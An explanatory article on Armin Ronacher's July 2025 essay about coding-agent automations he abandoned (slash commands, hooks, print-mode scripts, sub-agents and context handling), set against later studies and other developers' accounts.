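# Armin Ronacher's "Agentic Coding Things That Didn't Work": the abandoned experiments and what they show about coding agents

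## Ronacher's setup in July 2025 and how he judged an automation

*Agentic Coding Things That Didn't Work* is an essay by the programmer Armin Ronacher, published on his blog on 30 July 2025. In it he described the ways he had tried to automate his work with a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write, run and correct software. He had given up most of them. Ronacher created Flask, a widely used framework for building web applications in Python. He said in his June 2025 talk *Agentic Coding* that he had spent a decade at the software company Sentry, where he was the first engineer. He left Sentry in 2025 to start a company. In *A Year Of Vibes*, published in December 2025, he dated his "growing obsession" with Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent, to April or May.

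### What a coding agent does

The language model inside a coding agent only takes in and produces text, so a program around it, the harness, carries out its actions. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, such as opening a file, changing it or running a command. When the model requests a tool, the harness runs it and adds the result to the text. The model then produces its next output, and the cycle repeats until it produces a closing message instead of another request. Unlike a chatbot without tools, which stops after proposing code, an agent can run the code, receive the error message and try a correction.

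Ronacher gave an example in *Agentic Coding Recommendations*, a post from June 2025. His agent had changed part of a web application and ran the command that starts the development server. The command failed with a message that the services were already running. The agent then printed the recent log, which showed that the server was working, and moved on to testing the change in a remote-controlled browser. It could recover because Ronacher had altered the start command to fail with a clear message if the server was already running, and had sent all output to a file that the agent could read. Before he altered the command, the agent would launch a second copy of the server on the same port.

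A model's context is everything it has available at a given moment, including instructions, the conversation, the contents of opened files and the output of commands. Space in the context is limited, and in Ronacher's experience noisy output and wrong turns made the agent's later work worse. A new session also starts without the previous conversation. CLAUDE.md, a file of standing project instructions that Claude Code reads at the start of a session, partly makes up for this. In one instruction, Ronacher explained that the application wrote its outgoing emails to the log in debug mode. Knowing this, the agent could register a test user, find the confirmation link in the log and complete the sign-in without help. But the file takes up context in every session, whatever the task, and Ronacher warned in his talk that an overlong one does not help.

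### The June 2025 setup

Ronacher expected his June recommendations to "age very poorly", and they are best read as a record of that summer. He paid $100 a month for Claude Code and used only Anthropic's Sonnet model, whose output he preferred to that of the more expensive Opus. He usually assigned the agent a whole job and let it finish, rarely interrupting. He opened his code editor mostly for final edits.

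He also turned off the prompts that ask the user to approve Claude Code's actions. The option for this is `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which Ronacher shortened to `claude-yolo`, and he calls working this way yolo mode. He granted that people might call it irresponsible. He thought one could manage the risk by moving the development environment into Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, but he found that watching the agent a bit worked surprisingly well even without a container.

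Ronacher's tools were mostly ordinary scripts. He barely used MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting agents to extra tools, because the connecting programs were sometimes unreliable and Claude Code was already good at running regular command-line software. To inspect a database, for instance, the agent used the database's own command-line client. He wanted tools to respond fast, give clear errors and keep working even when used completely wrong. Speed mattered because agents constantly write and run small test programs, and a session goes much faster when each test takes milliseconds than when it needs a minute to start.

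Ronacher recommended keeping the code itself simple, choosing functions with long descriptive names over classes and plain database queries over libraries that generate them. He advised putting permission checks where the agent would see them, because he found that it would almost certainly leave them out of new routes if they were in another file. He recommended the Go language for new server software. Python, the language of Flask and his own first choice, gave the agents more trouble, partly because some of its popular tools work through hidden mechanisms and partly because Python programs can be slow to start.

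By July he had a setup that suited him and needed very little extra tooling, so any automation had to improve on that.

### His rules for an automation

Claude Code was gaining features quickly, and Ronacher tried many of them: stored prompts, scripts that run automatically at fixed moments, model calls inside scripts, and agents that start other agents. The July essay reports what he did not stick with. He wrote that these approaches might be good ideas and might work, but that he had not managed to make them work. He thought other people could perhaps learn from the failures. He went back to talking to the agent at length, which he found worked better than elaborate prompts written in advance.

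These attempts led Ronacher to automate only tasks he had already done several times, and to delete helpers he stopped using. Many helpers failed because he could not get himself to use them, forgot they existed, or kept adjusting them endlessly. Leftover commands also clutter a project and confuse the other people working on it. The deletion rule is easy to apply because it requires no measurement, and disuse is decent evidence that a helper was not saving much effort. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the helper's output, because people forget good tools too.

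Ronacher tested the helpers he did use by having the agent do the same task three times, then checking how much the results varied and whether he would accept each one. He called this "no exact science" and admitted that he lacked the time and motivation to evaluate all his workflows thoroughly.

### What three runs can show

Ronacher did not spell out whether he also ran the plain prompt three times, but he wanted to know whether the automation produced better results, and that takes a comparison. Suppose he did, that the runs are independent, and that the plain prompt gives an acceptable result 60% of the time and the automation 80%. The automation would be very worthwhile, because it would halve the failures. The chance that all three runs are acceptable is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, for the automation and 22% for the plain prompt. Working through every combination of scores from zero to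 three gives the middle row below. The other rows use the same method for a useless automation and a spectacular one.

| Plain prompt acceptable | Automation acceptable | Automation ahead | Tied | Automation behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 34% | 32% | 34% |
| 60% | 80% | 54% | 30% | 15% |
| 20% | 90% | 95% | 4% | under 1% |

The worthwhile automation comes out ahead only a little more than half the time and the useless one a third of the time, so a win in three runs against three should change Ronacher's opinion only slightly. To tell 60% from 80% by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference), he would need about 80 runs of each, which no one will do for a helper that fixes grammar. Even that many runs of one task would only show how much the model's output varies on that task, and a helper has to work on next week's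 tasks.

The check works better for large differences, as the last row shows. It is also good at exposing erratic helpers, since one that fails half the time has a seven in eight chance of failing at least once in three runs. A programmer also learns more from reading the three solutions side by side than from a score alone. If the three attempts edit three different sets of files, that is a warning even if each would pass.

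Ronacher gave another reason for the check, which holds even if the test is weak. Forcing himself to evaluate an automation made him less likely to "just blindly assume it helps". He saw that assumption as a danger because automation already made it easier to stop thinking about the work.

By December he acknowledged that he had little evidence for his other preferences. He had said openly all year that he had no success with MCP, but he had little beyond his own experience to support his view, and others were enthusiastic about it. He wrote of his choice of model, "I have nothing beyond vibes to back up my preference for Claude." A friend who had got him hooked on Claude had since switched to Codex, OpenAI's agent, and was happy with it.

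### How well developers judge their own gains

Controlled evidence suggests that vibes are a poor guide, at least to speed. In the spring of 2025, when Ronacher took up Claude Code, the research organisation METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all of the tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

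This does not show that AI was slowing Ronacher down. The developers mostly used older Claude models in the editor Cursor, which fewer than half of them had used before, and they were working in large, mature projects with high standards. The result is also dated. METR started a second trial in August 2025, and Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explained why its data are an unreliable guide to the current effect. METR (2026) estimated that developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, though both ranges of uncertainty include no effect. The real gain is probably bigger, because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI, and one developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR thinks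 AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026, but regards its own estimates of the size of the effect as quite unreliable.

Those estimates have since grown. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public output of two of them, and concluded that both were overstating their gains.

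Practice may not fix this. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three preregistered studies with 2,691 participants on small tasks such as arithmetic and editing a sentence. People predicted that a chatbot would save them 55.7 seconds on average, but it saved 7.5. Participants first assigned to use AI chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, against 27.7% for those who had started without it, and they misjudged its speed more. The size of the error will not carry over to handing an agent a two-hour programming job, but the finding still gives reason to doubt that heavy use teaches people what a tool is worth.

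Reviews of the wider literature find a similar split. In *Vibe Coding* (2026), self-reported and vendor-reported gains are the highest and independently measured gains the lowest, with roughly seventy percentage points between the extremes. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), positive findings are most common in studies that rely on perception, while neutral or negative findings are much more common with objective measures. People can also underestimate their gains. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) includes an experiment in which participants estimated their gain at about 35% when it was actually larger.

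Ronacher's check avoids the hardest part of judging an automation, which is estimating how long the work would have taken without it. He only had to decide whether the code in front of him was acceptable. But he was judging the output of a helper he had built himself, and he knew which results came from it. The check also leaves out time, including the time he spent building and adjusting the helper.

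METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot from November that applied the same idea more rigorously. Researchers asked all participants to speed up a script that trains a model, and randomly assigned each of them one of two Claude models. Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. The figures don't depend on anyone's impressions, but comparing two tools on one task took up to eight hours of each participant's working time, which is roughly why individual programmers rely on three runs and a judgement instead.

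### Henley's rule: automate anything done more than twice

In *Automating my job away*, Austin Henley (2026) describes trying a rule that, like Ronacher's, starts from repeated tasks but then takes the opposite approach. A friend who runs a startup tells his team never to do anything three times. Henley, who builds software tools, thought this was overkill because he had already automated 95% of his coding-related tasks. He tried it anyway, and by the second week he was following it wholeheartedly.

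Henley spends as little time as possible on each automation. He asks an agent to automate the task without giving it a specification or examples, checks where the attempt failed and asks for a correction. He was surprised by how far the first attempt often got. He also has the agent write "skills", stored instructions that let it decide when and how to use a script, so he doesn't have to remember to run it. This addresses one of Ronacher's complaints, that people forget to use the helpers they make. Henley also had the agent go through a week of his session logs and propose more things to automate. He found that automation changed how he worked as well as speeding up the work.

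Once Ronacher had automated the obvious work, the small jobs in between multiplied. A five-minute chore that used to come up once or twice a day now came up 10 to 20 times, taking 50 to 100 minutes a day instead of 5 or 10. He was also running several agents at once, and constantly switching between them led to silly mistakes that took more time to undo. He responded by automating the chores as well.

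Henley offers no measurements either, so his account doesn't show whether his rule works better than Ronacher's. Part of the disagreement is about time, since testing a helper three times can take longer than making it if it took only a minute to make. But Ronacher's check would also miss a problem that Henley describes in his overloaded days. Each of Henley's automations could have produced acceptable results three times out of three, and the chores between them would still have piled up.

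## Slash commands and hooks

The quickest helper to make in Claude Code is a slash command, a stored prompt that the user runs by typing a slash and a short name. Ronacher wrote many slash commands and kept a few, and found them less useful than he had expected.

### How a slash command works

In July 2025 a slash command was a text file in the folder `.claude/commands`. A file named `review.md` gave the user the command `/review`. When the user typed it, the harness filled in the file before sending it to the model. It replaced `$ARGUMENTS` with whatever the user had typed after the command's name. It also ran any shell command marked with a preceding exclamation mark and replaced that command with its output. The model then handled the result like any other request. Such a command gives the model no new abilities, but it saves typing and can gather current facts about the project. Anthropic's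 *Changelog* lists the ability to run shell commands this way under 24 June 2025, so it was new when Ronacher wrote his essay.

Ronacher disliked that users could pass a slash command only one unstructured string. If a command needed a file and an issue number, the model had to infer which was which. Claude Code also didn't complete file names after a slash command, and he found typing them out tedious.

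### The grammar command he kept

One slash command Ronacher did use fixes grammar mistakes in his blog posts. He keeps the blog in Git, which records versions of files. The command's prompt starts with the output of `git status`, which lists files that have changed since the last recorded version and new files that Git isn't tracking yet. The next line lets him name a specific file, but he usually leaves it blank.

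Suppose Ronacher has just drafted `agents.md` and types the command with nothing after it. The harness runs `git status`, which lists `agents.md` as untracked. The model receives the list, a blank file name and Ronacher's instructions to edit the named post or, if none is named, any posts that are new or have pending changes. The agent copies the draft to `agents.md.bak` and corrects the original, so Ronacher can compare the two.

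This works because the post Ronacher wants corrected is nearly always the one he has just been writing. He assumes Claude will pick the right file almost every time. The same approach would fail for a command that explains old code, since `git status` doesn't list unchanged files. Mistakes are also easy to undo, because the backup preserves the earlier text. But he has the agent delete any existing backup first, so running the command twice on a draft that Git has never recorded would destroy the only copy of the original wording.

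### The five he dropped

With `/fix-bug`, Claude fetched a bug report from GitHub, added extra context and tried to fix the bug. Ronacher saw no meaningful improvement over giving the agent the address of the report and saying how he thought the bug should be fixed. That spoken request is hard for any stored prompt to beat because it includes his own diagnosis of the particular bug. `/next-todo`, which took the next item from a to-do file and worked on it, didn't help much either, since finding the next item was already easy. He used it far less than he had expected.

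With `/commit`, Claude wrote the short message describing the change in a Git commit, which is a recorded version of the code. The messages never matched Ronacher's style, so he stopped using the command, though he hadn't given up on the idea.

Ronacher had really hoped that `/add-tests` would work. He planned to have Claude skip tests during development, then write them properly at the end using an elaborate prompt. The resulting tests weren't consistently better than the ones Claude wrote without the command, and he wasn't satisfied with either.

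`/fix-nits` tidied the layout of code with a formatter and fixed the likely mistakes that a linter flagged. Ronacher never got into the habit of typing it. He also didn't need it, because Claude could already do the job, and with a line in CLAUDE.md he could just say "fix lint".

The different reasons for abandoning these commands call for different remedies. A command that someone forgets to use might still be a good one, and running it automatically could solve the problem. Giving the agent examples of Ronacher's old commit messages might have fixed the style of the new ones. `/fix-bug` seems harder to make worthwhile, because a better model would also do better with a plain request without the command.

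### Hooks and the wrong moment to format

A hook is a script that the harness runs automatically at a fixed moment, such as before a command or after a file edit, so nobody has to remember to use it. The script receives the details of the action, including the exact command the agent is about to run, and can either allow the action or block it and give the model a reason. The harness runs the script every time, even if the model overlooks an instruction in CLAUDE.md.

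Anthropic released hooks on 30 June 2025, a month before the essay. Ronacher tried hard to make them work but saw no gain in efficiency. He wanted the agent to run Python through uv, a tool that supplies the packages each project needs, but it kept running plain `python`. A hook could block that command but couldn't change it to `uv run python`. He also reported that blocking didn't work in yolo mode, which he used.

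Ronacher also complained about formatting. He could run a formatter after every edit, but he wanted it to run once, at the end of a long editing session. Claude Code's edit tool replaces one exact piece of text with another. If the agent writes a line with single quotes and the formatter changes them to double quotes, the agent's copy no longer matches the file. Formatting after every edit therefore often forced Claude to read the file again before it could safely change a line, which used up context.

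He may have missed a way to do this. Claude Code already had a "Stop" hook by 3 July, which runs whenever Claude finishes responding, according to Anthropic's guide. Because Ronacher rarely interrupted the agent, the end of a response was often the end of an editing session. The agent might still have to re-read files if he then asked for more changes, but not after every edit.

Automatic checks after each edit can also be redundant. In a May 2026 Hacker News thread, one developer described searching the logs of 627 Claude Code sessions for reports that a type checker had inserted automatically. Claude had acted on one of the 33 findings and dismissed the rest as unrelated or as older problems. The developer thought Claude would have caught the one it acted on anyway, because it usually ran the same checker itself.

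### The fake Python

Ronacher solved his uv problem without hooks. When someone types `python`, the shell searches a list of folders, known as the PATH, and runs the first program it finds with that name. Ronacher created a folder called `.claude/interceptors`, put a script named `python` in it, and started Claude Code with that folder at the front of the PATH. The script prints "This project uses uv, please use 'uv run python' instead." and exits with an error code.

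If the agent runs `python test.py`, the shell finds the fake `python` first. The harness returns its message to the model as the result of a failed command, and the model usually requests `uv run python test.py` next. That command starts the real Python because uv puts the project's own Python ahead of the fake on the PATH.

An error message that includes the exact fix is a good way to steer an agent because it arrives just when the agent has to decide what to do next. A line in CLAUDE.md could supply the same fact, but the agent would have read it at the start of the session, perhaps dozens of files earlier. The fake Python also uses no context until the agent makes the mistake, and it works in yolo mode because it doesn't depend on Claude Code's permission system. It doesn't provide security, though, because an agent can bypass it by typing the full path to the real Python.

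Both of Ronacher's complaints about redirecting commands are now out of date. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a hook that runs before a command can replace it by returning `updatedInput`. Claude Fast, a website with an unofficial copy of the release notes, dates this change to 8 October 2025, ten weeks after the essay. Anthropic also states that blocking now works in yolo mode.

A rewriting hook avoids the failed attempt but takes more care to write, because its script has to find `python` inside longer commands such as `cd api && python test.py`. The hook also receives only the command that the agent typed. If the agent runs a build script that calls `python` further down, only the fake `python` catches the call, which is useful unless the build script had a good reason to use plain Python. In "auto mode", where a classifier reviews the agent's actions, Anthropic also sometimes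 has to deny a rewritten command because the classifier reviewed the original version. The fake works with any coding agent that uses the PATH, and it still looks like the better choice for a single substitution like this one.

### Talking and pasting

Ronacher estimated that 95% of his workflow was talking to the machine. He left the audio input on, gave the agent plenty of context and put his train of thought into the prompt. Much of the rest was copy and paste, and he kept collections of links to paste in when needed. Sometimes he downloaded files in advance, put them in a folder that Git ignored and told the agent about them. He still had to be selective about what he included, but he found that some extra text did less harm than letting the agent search in the wrong places.

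Ronacher preferred this to elaborate stored prompts only for developers who have no rigorous rules that they follow consistently. He doesn't put emojis or standard prefixes in his commit messages, and he doesn't enforce a template for pull requests, which are proposed changes that other people review, so he has less structure to teach the agent. The failure of `/commit` complicates this a little, because he clearly did have a style but hadn't managed to put it into a prompt.

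Suppose a team has five firm rules, such as starting every commit message with a ticket number and including a way to undo every database change. If a developer remembers to mention each rule 95% of the time, and the lapses are independent, only 77% of requests will include all five. A stored prompt works better than plain talk in this case because it includes every rule each time, and a new colleague gets the same prompt as everyone else.

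The team still shouldn't put every rule in a prompt. A script can reject a commit message that lacks a ticket number, and if the error message shows the right format, the agent can correct itself, as it does with the fake Python. Stored instructions make more sense for rules that require judgement, such as which changes are important enough to announce to users.

### Experiments on stored instructions

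Later experiments mostly support Ronacher on getting working code and the team on conventions. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) tested files like CLAUDE.md with several models and agents. The files did not generally help agents solve more tasks, and they raised the cost by more than 20% on average, whether developers or language models had written them. Agents followed the instructions well, but general descriptions of the project didn't help, even though model providers recommend them. The paper concludes that the files are useful for specifying non-standard coding practices, which is close to Ronacher's condition.

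*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared different ways of supplying such instructions in 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex. The choice made no measurable difference to whether the code was correct. The agents failed because they designed features badly or connected the parts wrongly, not because they lacked facts about the project. With only 17 tasks from three projects, Khatri could rule out effects larger than about 10 to 15 percentage points but not smaller ones. Tests of correctness also don't measure whether commit messages follow a team's rules.

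Slash commands are more like skills, the stored instructions that Henley's agent writes for itself, because both load only for a particular job. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) reports 3,920 comparisons of the same task with and without a skill. Only a few skills helped, by up to 17.7 percentage points, because they supplied steps the agent would otherwise have left out. This fits Ronacher's experience quite well. His grammar command includes a backup that an agent might skip, while `/fix-nits` described work that Claude already knew how to do.

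The value of a skill also depends on the model. *Signal or Noise?* (Yang, 2026) tested 31 public skills on 1,000 web development tasks. One comparison used irrelevant text of the same length to separate the effect of the advice from the effect of a longer prompt. The skills did most of their harm on the easy early tasks. Among the skills that helped, lists of mistakes to avoid worked better than long examples. But a skill's ranking with one model was a poor predictor of its ranking with another, so Yang recommends testing skills again for each model. By that standard, Ronacher's verdicts on his commands were no longer reliable after he changed models.

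Few people seem to do this kind of maintenance. In *From Anatomy to Smells*, Hong (2026) checked real skill files against published guidelines for writing them. Over 99% broke at least one guideline, and revisions rarely removed the faults. A skill that breaks a guideline can still be useful, and such a high failure rate may partly reflect the guidelines themselves. Still, the findings give some support to Ronacher's habit of deleting what he doesn't use.

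### Steinberger's version of plain talk

Peter Steinberger, a software developer, came to much the same view in his 2025 post *Just talk to it*. Agents were writing nearly all his code, and he had between three and eight running at a time. He dismissed most of what people were building around them as a charade. He had a handful of slash commands and rarely used them. One was `/commit`, but he usually just typed "commit". He saved the full command for when several agents had left many unfinished changes in the same folder and one of them might commit another's work. An agent can't infer that it is sharing a folder with others, so it makes sense to store that information in a command.

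Steinberger also advised asking for tests after each feature or fix, in the same session, and said this produced far better tests. Ronacher had put off writing tests until the end, so the timing of `/add-tests` may have been as much of a problem as its prompt.

The two men talked to their agents differently. Steinberger had dictated very long prompts to Claude, but after switching to Codex he often needed only a sentence or two and a screenshot. He also had an instruction file of about 800 lines, written by Codex, that covered naming, preferred code patterns, database changes and testing. He could keep his requests short partly because that file already contained so much. His experience is good evidence against elaborate commands, but much weaker evidence against stored instructions. He also worked alone, so he had no colleagues to keep consistent.

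### What became of slash commands

Anthropic later fixed several of the problems Ronacher described. The first release after 5 August 2025 let users mention files in a command's arguments. In January 2026, Anthropic merged slash commands with skills, though old command files still work. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* describes numbered and named arguments, so a command can now receive a file and an issue number separately. Claude can also load a skill on its own when it seems relevant, which helps with forgotten commands like `/fix-nits`, but the skill's description takes up context even when nobody uses it. The `/skill-doctor` command shows how often each skill is used and how much context it takes up, and flags skills that have never run, which Ronacher had to notice himself.

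Anthropic recommends creating a skill when you keep pasting the same instructions into the chat, but Ronacher was happy to keep pasting them. None of the changes addresses his objection to `/fix-bug`, which was that a plain request worked just as well.

Users were still arguing about this in the May 2026 Hacker News thread, with Claude Code's built-in `/code-review` command as the example. One commenter counted five ways to get a code review, including a command, a skill and simply asking, and called them all variations on inserting "a canned prompt". For this commenter, asking worked well enough. A defender replied that `/code-review` gives the model a structured process and starts several independent agents to examine the code from different angles. Another pointed out that a reviewer with a fresh context doesn't inherit the assumptions of the session that wrote the code. The first commenter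 accepted that a fresh context could help, but said you could get one by opening a new conversation and pasting in your own review prompt.

That is true, but starting and coordinating several reviewers by hand is a lot more work than typing "commit", so `/code-review` is a better candidate for packaging than most of the commands Ronacher dropped. In *What have we learned about building agentic AI tools?*, Goedecke recommends slash commands for extra functions such as switching models or submitting a pull request. One commenter in the thread wanted to go further, reserving them for controlling the harness and keeping stored prompts in a separate list where users could read and edit them before sending.

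Even a packaged review may depend on the instructions the user adds. Another commenter tried the most expensive version of the command three times, though the third run never started. The first run, with no added instructions, found only a couple of typos in text files. For the second, the commenter described several kinds of bugs known to be in the code, and that run found six problems.

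## Model calls inside scripts, sub-agents and context

Ronacher was at first very optimistic about print mode, which lets a script call Claude Code once and use the text it returns. For example, a script can run `claude -p "Summarise this error log"` and wait for the summary before continuing.

Ronacher wanted scripts made mostly of ordinary code, with a model call only where the task needs judgement. To record a change in Git, for example, the model would write the message, and the script would run `git commit` and then `gh pr`, GitHub's command for pull requests. He also had Claude create a script that loads mock data, which developers use to try out an application. He wanted about 90% of such a script to be deterministic, giving the same result every time, and 10% to be model output.

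A script might fill a shop's database with 50 customers and 200 orders. Ordinary code can attach every order to an existing customer and make the totals add up. The model is more useful for writing believable customer complaints. But the script has to detect errors in the model's output, such as 49 customers instead of 50 or an introductory sentence before the data.

Ronacher liked this division because he found inference "too much like a slot machine". Much programming work is rigid, and programmers love formatters and linters because the results are unambiguous. He thinks using a model for a job that doesn't need one is the wrong approach. But print mode was slow and hard to debug, and he couldn't get reliable results from it or from Anthropic's library for the same purpose. He still used print mode, though less than he would have liked.

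An example in Anthropic's 2025 documentation used print mode differently. A single call asked Claude to stage the user's changes and write a set of commits, and let it run shell commands to do so. This leaves the fixed steps to the model as well. In Ronacher's version, the model writes only the commit message, so a bad reply can't affect anything else.

### How failures add up

Ronacher gave no failure rates, so this example assumes that each model call succeeds 95% of the time, that the calls are independent, and that the script needs all of them. Five calls would then all succeed about 77% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for the developer with five rules to remember. The last column shows the results if the script catches every failure and retries that call once.

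| Model calls | Clean runs, no checks | Clean runs, one retry after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | over 99% |
| 5 | 77% | 99% |
| 10 | 60% | 98% |
| 20 | 36% | 95% |

A script can be 90% ordinary code and still fail in nearly a quarter of its runs. The ordinary code makes failure less likely only if it checks the model's replies. It can easily detect a missing customer, but it can't easily detect that a fluent commit message describes the wrong change. Asking another model to check the message adds another unreliable step.

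Print mode now makes the easy checks easier. According to Anthropic, a script can require a reply in a fixed structure and detect a failed run from its exit code. However, the structure check accepts a rule that a field must be an email address without enforcing it, so the mock customers could still have broken addresses. A "bare" mode starts faster because it skips CLAUDE.md, hooks and other local configuration. It should also help with debugging, since a colleague's personal settings can no longer change the result.

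### Newer models that made more mistakes

A year later, Ronacher found a case where newer models were less reliable than older ones. Pi, an open-source coding agent he was working on, has an edit tool that can make several replacements in one call. For each replacement, the model has to supply only the old text and the new text. Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, reported that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added nonexistent fields, such as `requireUnique` or `oldText2`, which older Claude models didn't do. In the bad calls he inspected, the old and new text were correct, but Pi rejected the calls because of the extra fields and prompted the model to retry.

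Ronacher could reproduce the fault only by continuing another user's saved session, in which the model had already read files and diagnosed a problem. A fresh request to edit a file didn't trigger it. In the continued session, Opus 4.8 failed around 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the failure rate. Turning on strict mode, which makes the model follow the tool's definition, eliminated the failures in his runs.

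Ronacher hypothesized that the models invent fields because Anthropic now trains them in Claude Code or something very like it. When he examined Claude Code's compressed source code, he found that the program silently drops unknown fields and accepts several alternative names for the real ones. If the training harness does the same, a call with an invented field still completes the task and earns the same reward as a clean one, so training does little to discourage invented fields.

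Claude Code's edit tool also has an optional field, `replace_all`. Ronacher guessed that the model had learned to add an optional field at the end of an edit. Pi's format has none, so the model makes up a plausible field name, different each time.

This fits the variety of invented names and their position at the end of the edit. The OpenAI Codex models he tested didn't have the problem either. But he couldn't see how Anthropic trains its models, and the 20% figure comes from one user's session, so it is weak evidence of how often other users would see the fault. The technology writer Drew Breunig similarly argued, in a conversation published by MLOps Community, that tuning models for agentic coding may make them worse for programs that don't resemble the lab's own harness.

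The programmer Simon Willison asked whether harnesses like Pi should now include several edit tools and choose the one that suits the user's model. That would help with editing, but a home-made script would still have its own formats. A working script can start failing after a model upgrade, even if the new model is better at programming. Ronacher had been sceptical of strict mode because forcing a model into a fixed format can lower the quality of its output, but this fault made him considerably less sceptical.

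### What sub-agents are for

A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do a single task. In Claude Code, the main agent writes a description of the task, and the harness gives it to a new agent with an empty conversation. The sub-agent reads files and runs commands in its own context, then sends back a report.

Using a sub-agent can save context. Suppose an agent must read 20 files of 2,000 tokens each to learn how an application handles passwords, where a token is a word or piece of a word. If the main agent reads them, it carries 40,000 tokens of code for the rest of the session, whereas a sub-agent could read them and return a 500-token summary. Sub-agents can also save time, since three of them can investigate three questions at once.

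Ronacher frequently used Claude Code's task tool, which starts sub-agents, for both purposes. According to Willison's notes on Ronacher's June 2025 talk, he also suggested having Claude Code run Google's Gemini CLI for extra tasks to avoid using up Claude's context. Shortly before the July essay, Anthropic added a feature for defining specialised sub-agents in advance, each with its own instructions and permitted tools, but Ronacher hadn't found it any easier to use.

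Ronacher didn't get good results from sub-agents outside investigative tasks. He warned that tasks that don't parallelise well, especially those mixing reads and writes, "create chaos".

### Two agents editing related files

Suppose a function in `users.py` looks up a customer and raises an error if there isn't one. Agent A has to change the function to return an empty value instead. Meanwhile, agent B has to add refunds to `billing.py`, which uses the function.

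B reads `users.py` first and writes refund code that catches the error. A then changes the function to return an empty value instead of raising the error. The first refund for a missing customer will crash when B's code tries to read an email address from that empty value. Neither agent made a mistake given what it had read, and no lines of their code conflict.

Running the tests makes things worse, because if agent A runs them while agent B is halfway through an edit, they fail for reasons unrelated to A's change. A may then start repairing B's unfinished code, and B's next edit will fail because the text it was meant to replace is gone.

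Anthropic now lets a sub-agent work in a worktree, a separate copy of the project. That would keep B's half-finished work out of A's tests. It wouldn't fix the refund bug, because B would still have read the old function. Git would merge the two sets of changes without reporting a conflict, and the bug would appear only if someone tested a refund for a missing customer.

Investigation avoids all of this because reading a file doesn't change it, so two agents can read the same file in any order without breaking each other's work. They can still misunderstand it or leave something important out of their reports.

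Anthropic came to recommend much the same division. Its *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends sub-agents for research and independent tasks, and advises against them when two agents would edit the same file or each step needs the full output of the one before. Claude Code's built-in agent for exploring code cannot edit files. Anthropic is more optimistic than Ronacher about parallel writing, and suggests using three sub-agents to make the same kind of change in three separate files. That should work if the files are independent, but separate files such as `users.py` and `billing.py` can still depend on each other.

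### Which work suits parallel sessions

Tim Dettmers, a professor who had used coding agents for eight months, considered the same question in January 2026 for work of all kinds. He thought parallel sessions suited software because a project has many separate bugs, features and reviews, and their number grows with the project. He thought most other tasks couldn't benefit. He mostly used agents for writing, such as blog posts and grant proposals, where he preferred to let them work independently in short bursts and then give feedback.

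Dettmers sounds more positive than Ronacher about parallel work in software, but they were mostly discussing tasks of different sizes. Unrelated bugs can go to separate sessions, but an agent using sub-agents has to divide up a single feature, whose parts usually depend on each other. Dettmers also wrote that he no longer writes much code, so his account is better evidence of the limits of parallel work outside software than of its success in software.

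### Starting again with notes

Ronacher often got better results from simpler alternatives to sub-agents. He started a new session, wrote his thoughts in a Markdown file, or asked o3, an OpenAI model, in its chat interface.

A new session starts with an empty context, as a sub-agent does, but Ronacher decides what to carry over. He can read and correct the notes before the next session starts. With a sub-agent, the main agent writes the task description, and the sub-agent doesn't see the earlier conversation or the files that the main agent has read. If Ronacher mentioned earlier that customers can share an email address, the sub-agent will know this only if the main agent passes it on.

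Writing notes takes the programmer's time, and it doesn't let several agents work at once. Sub-agents are probably still the better choice for a few investigations that each produce a short answer. Ronacher himself used them again in September 2026, when he let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra start its own sub-agents during a long unattended run.

### Too much context, or too little

Ronacher described context as a major unsolved problem. He tried to help agents find the right information in files and command output, but they still fetched too much or too little. In long sessions, they lost track of things from the beginning. He thought stored prompts made this harder because people write them before knowing what the session will contain.

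The same problem explains some of the other failures. A print-mode call can do poorly because it has only the context the script passed to it. Ronacher (2025), in *Agent Design Is Still Hard*, describes a similar case in an agent he was building with colleagues. The agent reported to people by email, and a second, faster model adjusted the tone of each message. The messages got worse, partly because the second model had too little information about the task. Giving it more of the main agent's context made it expensive and didn't fully solve the problem. The second model also sometimes included internal details in the email, such as the steps the agent had taken.

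Too much context causes different problems. The invented fields in Pi's edit calls are one of the few that Ronacher measured. The same model handled a fresh request correctly but failed about a fifth of the time with a long history. His test can't separate the effect of the history's length from that of its content, but removing part of the history clearly helped.

He recommended reminders for agents that lose track of the task. Each time the agent uses a tool, the harness can add a note about the overall goal or anything that has changed. A simple example is Claude Code's to-do tool, which repeats the agent's own task list back to it. The list contains nothing new, but it repeats the goal near the end of the context, thousands of lines after it first appeared.

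### Keeping the failed attempts

In December 2025, Ronacher warned against deleting all failed attempts to save context, because a model that can't see them will make the same mistakes again. He called this "value in failures".

Suppose an agent adds a database index to fix a slow page, runs the tests and gets 300 lines of output showing that the page is just as slow. If the harness removes the whole attempt from the context, the agent may try the index again. Keeping everything would leave the 300 lines in the context for the rest of the session. One line would be enough: "Added an index on `orders.date`; no improvement, because the delay is in the image server."

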